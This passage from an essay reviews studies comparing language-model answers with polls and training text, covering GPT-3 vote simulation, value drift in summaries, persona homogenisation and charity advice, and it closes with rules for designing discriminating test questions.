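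The multiplication assumes that each question is separate evidence. Six questions about gun control might provide little more evidence than one, and a single mismatch counts for only 4 to 1. The match rates here are invented too, though a researcher could estimate real ones from an open model with a published corpus. The ratio also compares only two explanations, and both could be wrong.

### GPT-3 and American voters

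The GPT-3 study that introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" is the best-known report of agreement between a model's answers and public attitudes. The researchers wrote first-person backstories from survey participants' race, age, party, ideology, church attendance and other traits. They then recorded the probability that GPT-3 would complete a sentence about each person's presidential vote with the Republican candidate's name.

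| Election | Republican share according to GPT-3 | Republican share among participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it can't have memorised anyone's 2020 vote. This is good evidence that such matches don't come only from memory. It does less to show that the questions were hard, because the backstories included the person's party, and party predicted votes in 2020 much as it had in 2016. GPT-3 did badly with independents who leaned towards neither party, especially in 2020.

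A harder test used 12 questions from the 2016 survey. GPT-3 predicted each answer from the other 11, and the researchers measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related, on a scale from 0 to 1. The strength of these relationships differed by an average of 0.026 between GPT-3's answers and the human participants' answers. GPT-3 probably could not have matched so many relationships so closely by knowing only party lines, although the survey was old enough that GPT-3 could have memorized some of the results from its training text.

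None of this supports the assumption that the majority view in the training text is also the majority view among the public. The researchers expected the two to differ because people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. So they took the mix of backstories from the survey and used GPT-3 only to predict how each kind of person would vote.

This correction can turn a majority in the text into a minority in the model's answers. In an invented example, 80% of city dwellers and 20% of country dwellers support a tax. City dwellers wrote 70% of the relevant text but make up 40% of the public. Support is then 62% in the text (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and 44% among the public (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2). If the backstories follow the census, a model that has learned both groups' views perfectly will match the public at 44%, so most of its answers will oppose the tax even though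 most of the text supports it.

### GPT-3's American accent

*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 on an early GPT-3. The model had very little post-training, so training towards acceptable views is unlikely to explain the results. About 93% of its training text was in English, and the researchers suspected that much of it carried American values. To test this, they asked GPT-3 to summarise texts that conflict with those values and checked whether the summaries changed the moral message.

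The researchers ran English texts six times and most others ten or twelve times, at a temperature of 0.3. They compared the changes with surveys where they could.

| Text | Runs | What happened to its values | American survey figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 summaries kept them; 1 warned of gun confiscation | 47% put gun rights ahead of gun control |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 kept them | 25% think women often invent or exaggerate claims of abuse |
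| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | 20 | 6 kept them; 10 drifted | 32% think immigration increases unemployment |
| French government text on secularism | 12 | 1 kept them | None given |
| UN convention on women's rights | 8 | 7 kept them | 62% are on the less accepting half of a scale about abortion |

The original French text presents secularism as a source of unity and a guarantee of freedom, but the summaries shifted to the rise of Islamism, and one included the claim that many people see Muslims as a threat to France. If a base model keeps changing a text in the same direction, it probably learned to do so from other text on the subject.

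It is much less clear that GPT-3 moved towards the views of most Americans. Nearly all the survey figures given with the drifts are below 50%. The exception is the 69.5% of Americans who ranked freedom above security, but 51.2% of Australians did too. Johnson and colleagues wanted to compare the two countries, and Americans are more attached to guns than Australians are, but that difference doesn't show what most Americans think.

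Inferring what most of the training text says also depends on the model's most common answer, and four of its six summaries of the firearms law were faithful, which is evidence against the drift reflecting a majority. Johnson and colleagues counted a text as having drifted if even one run did. That makes sense for their purpose, since a rare distortion can still reach many people when millions use a model.

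When GPT-3 summarized the UN convention, it kept the message that women may decide how many children to have, and one summary called abortion a human right, although most American respondents leaned towards disapproval. Johnson and colleagues suggest that language negotiated between many countries is harder to distort. It may also be that most text resembling a UN convention already shares its values. In that case, GPT-3's summaries reflected text similar to the prompt rather than American opinion. That would support the claim that answers depend on training text, but it would weaken the case for using polls to check that claim.

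### Common sense as a test

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) explicitly assume that the more often people endorse a statement in the training data, the more likely a model is to accept it. They add that the link between a model's confidence and the share of people who agree is "not theoretically substantiated" and rests on earlier successes in approximating public opinion. Citing their results as evidence for that link therefore risks circular reasoning. For base models, the pretraining loss gives a theoretical reason to expect answers to follow the text, but not to expect the text to match what people think.

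The study used 4,407 statements, from "Plants cannot survive without light" to aphorisms about morality. For each statement, about 23 people said whether they agreed and whether they thought most others would. Thirty-five models answered the same two questions.

The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82% on a measure that combines agreeing with the human majority and predicting it correctly. It beat 64.5% of the human participants, but 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median. The 82% score is weaker support for the inference than it may seem, because many of the statements are plain facts. Almost all the models did better on facts and statements about the physical world than on opinions and social life, so a model's success with statements about plants and light is little evidence of how well it would do with statements about abortion.

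Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model as a whole population, reading a 90% probability of "yes" as agreement by 90% of simulated people. They scored each statement by how close the population came to unanimity and how well its members predicted one another's answers. The highest correlation between a model's scores and the human scores was 0.43, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.13. These correlations concern how strongly people agree, so a model could have a low correlation and still give the majority's answer on most statements.

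The human majorities are uncertain too. Twelve of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which is 57% with a margin of error of about ±21 points. That estimate of public attitudes is too imprecise to test a model against.

### Averages that hide errors

Political scientists later repeated the backstory exercise with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They gave it the profiles of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 election surveys and asked how warmly each person felt towards various groups on a scale from 0 to 100. They collected 30 simulated answers for each person.

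The simulated national averages were all within a standard deviation of the human averages, and the groups came out in roughly the right order. But a standard deviation is a lenient limit, because people differ a great deal in how they rate the same group. The simulated Democrats and Republicans were also more hostile to each other's side than real ones, by 10 to 20 points in some comparisons, and these exaggerations partly cancelled out in the national averages.

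When the researchers examined how traits such as age, race and income related to people's feelings, 48% of the relationships differed significantly between the simulated and the real data. About a third of those went in the opposite direction. The results also changed between April and July 2023, when OpenAI updated the model. Shor and colleagues complain that later work tends to cite this study as a success because the averages matched.

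Errors about age and income can matter even though the inference concerns only the majority. If a national average is right because errors in opposite directions cancelled, there is no reason to expect them to cancel on the next question.

### Abortion and immigration

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* is most directly relevant to sensitive subjects. It asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 two questions from the 2020 election survey, and had them answer as 395 kinds of people defined by sex, race, education and religion. About half of the survey's participants thought a woman should always be able to get an abortion, and 55% wanted to let unauthorised immigrants earn citizenship under certain conditions.

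The models made these groups look far more united than they are. In about 40% of the groups in the survey, some of them tiny, more than 95% of members gave the same answer on abortion. GPT-4's answers showed that level of agreement in 80% of the groups. On immigration, the share of groups was 30% in the survey and nearly 100% for every model except the smallest Llama.

The paper's accuracy scores show that a model can seem to match a group's views well even when its answers lack minority views. Accuracy is the chance that a random answer from the model agrees with a random person from the same group. On immigration, all four models scored 0.55, about what they would get by choosing conditional citizenship for everybody. A perfect copy of the survey's distribution would have scored only 0.45, and always giving each group's most common answer would have scored 0.59.

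The paper gives a short proof of why this pays. If a share p of people hold a view and the model expresses it with probability q, the chance of agreement is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This rises with q whenever p is above one half, so the best strategy is to give the majority view every time. The paper suggests that training pushes models to do this. That can't be right for pretraining, because the loss heavily penalises a model for giving a common minority view almost no probability. It is more plausible for post-training, which all four models had been through.

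On abortion, the prompt also changed the models' most common answer, which matters even to someone who only wants the majority opinion and doesn't mind losing the minority's. With no role, or a role defined by sex, race and education, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly chose the option that always permits abortion, as the public did. When the roles also included religion, their most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. Dividing the public into finer groups doesn't change its overall opinion, so whether these models pass the test depends on the prompt.

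### Questions that nobody has polled

If models learn public opinion from polls, they should do worse on questions that pollsters rarely ask. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, has tested this several times. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) gave models the profiles of 1,500 American adults. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, put approval of Donald Trump at 39%, close to the true 42%.

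The model did much worse on a new question about whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes. Among real people, 28% wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to keep them and 29% didn't know. Of the model's answers, 59% were for limiting the rules, 41% were for keeping them and none were "don't know", so the model got the most common position wrong.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) took 1,000 people from census data, estimated each person's party, ideology and past vote, and asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of every answer to 16 questions. The error averaged 6.6 points but varied widely.

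| Question | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Party vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error by only 0.1 points. Morris and colleagues point out that pollsters have published thousands of results about Trump for models to learn from.

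That may be the reason, but party affiliation also almost determines people's answers to the two questions on which the model did best, and the system told the model each person's party. The events in Venezuela happened after GPT-5.4's training, so its training text included neither polls nor ordinary writing about them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of how often pollsters ask a question, how partisan it is and how much people have written about it. Doing so would require a partisan question that people have written about a lot but pollsters haven't asked.

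Morris quotes a study by Kim and Lee in which a model predicted opinion on questions not included in a survey. Only about 12% of its estimates of population shares were correct within a 3-point margin. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* gives more reason for optimism, because it found that accuracy varies predictably between questions and groups. It proposes using models where they are likely to do well and real respondents elsewhere. Even if accuracy is predictable, success on one set of questions doesn't guarantee success on another.

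A model's answers can misstate public opinion and still match its training text. People who write about zoning may well favor building more than the public does, in which case GPT-4o-mini's 59% could reflect its corpus quite well. Nobody has counted the views in that corpus, so the zoning result doesn't refute the claim that answers follow the text. It does show that matching polls on Trump is no guide to whether a model's answers will match polls on other subjects.

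### Animals and charity

Whether models seem to agree with the public about animals depends largely on the question. Models support vegetarianism in *MillStone*, which looks like a clear mismatch with public attitudes, but they tolerate harm to farmed animals in *Speciesism in AI*, which looks like a match.

The two results may come from different text, since explicit arguments about vegetarianism may lean the opposite way from recipes and farming advice. Post-training could also explain the difference, if raters like favorable statements about vegetarianism but don't object to ordinary mentions of meat.

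A test from May 2026 produced a more surprising mismatch. Ten configurations of seven models said where they would donate money and which jobs are morally best. Many of the answers were typical of effective altruism, a small movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, often through cheap health programmes in poor countries or work on catastrophic risks.

On the question about money, answers from five of the ten configurations included the movement's principles unprompted, two of them by name, and answers from another two drew on its organisations or methods. On jobs, answers from seven endorsed the principles and those from the other three borrowed from them. Very few people choose charities or careers this way, so the answers can't reflect majority public attitudes. Claude's answers were no closer to the movement's views than ChatGPT's or Gemini's, so a deliberate effort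 by one developer is an unlikely cause.

The best defence of the inference is that most people never ask where to give money in general. They give to their church, a local hospital or a cause that has touched their family. Those who write about the general question may mostly be effective altruists or people influenced by them. If so, the models gave the most common answer in text that resembles the prompt, and step 2 of the inference predicts the mismatch with the public.

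Some evidence fits this reply. In a couple of attempts, Gemini gave nothing like an effective altruist's answer to a prompt about a parent who wanted to help others after their child had just been to hospital. But other people got recommendations similar to the original ones when they asked about religious giving and when they used Chinese models, so the effect isn't confined to one wording. The original test took only one answer per question from each configuration, and nobody counted the relevant text. This is a good candidate for a case where the training text differs from public attitudes, and counting that text could turn it into real evidence.

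### Choosing questions that can tell the explanations apart

A useful test needs questions on which the explanations predict different answers. If the question is whether to support or oppose a policy, researchers need to establish before asking the model which side most of the training text takes, which side most of the public takes, and which side post-training is likely to reward.

| Most of the text | Most of the public | View rewarded in post-training | What an answer in favour would suggest |
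|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | Against | Against | The model follows the text |
| Against | In favour | Against | The model has learned public opinion, perhaps from polls |
| Against | Against | In favour | Post-training set the answer |
| In favour | In favour | In favour | Nothing, since every explanation predicts it |

Most published comparisons with polls probably use mainly questions like those in the last row. A researcher can find the other kinds of questions by following these rules.

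1. Count the text first, in several public corpora, and keep only questions with a clear majority on the same side in all of them. Xu and colleagues' case on lethal injection, where the public and the documents disagreed, is a possible start.
2. Choose some disputes that people have written about at length but pollsters have ignored, and run a new survey on them. The model then has text to follow but no poll to remember.
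3. Find out what post-training rewards by examining published preference data, or by comparing the base and post-trained versions of an open model. A developer's public guidelines are a weaker substitute.
4. Remove questions that a simple rule would get right. If "always agree" or "always take the moderate option" matches the public on 80% of the questions, a model that matches on 85% has shown very little. Reversing half of the statements deals with the first rule, and including questions where the public takes a strong position deals with the second.
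5. Spread the questions over unrelated subjects, with the text leaning left on some and right on others. Otherwise a model's general political lean can decide every answer at once.
6. Ask the question directly, without a profile of the respondent. Profiles bring in the survey's own mix of people, and a mention of party can give the answer away.
7. Write down the match rate that each explanation predicts before collecting any answers. A researcher who sets the rates afterwards can make almost any result favour the preferred explanation.
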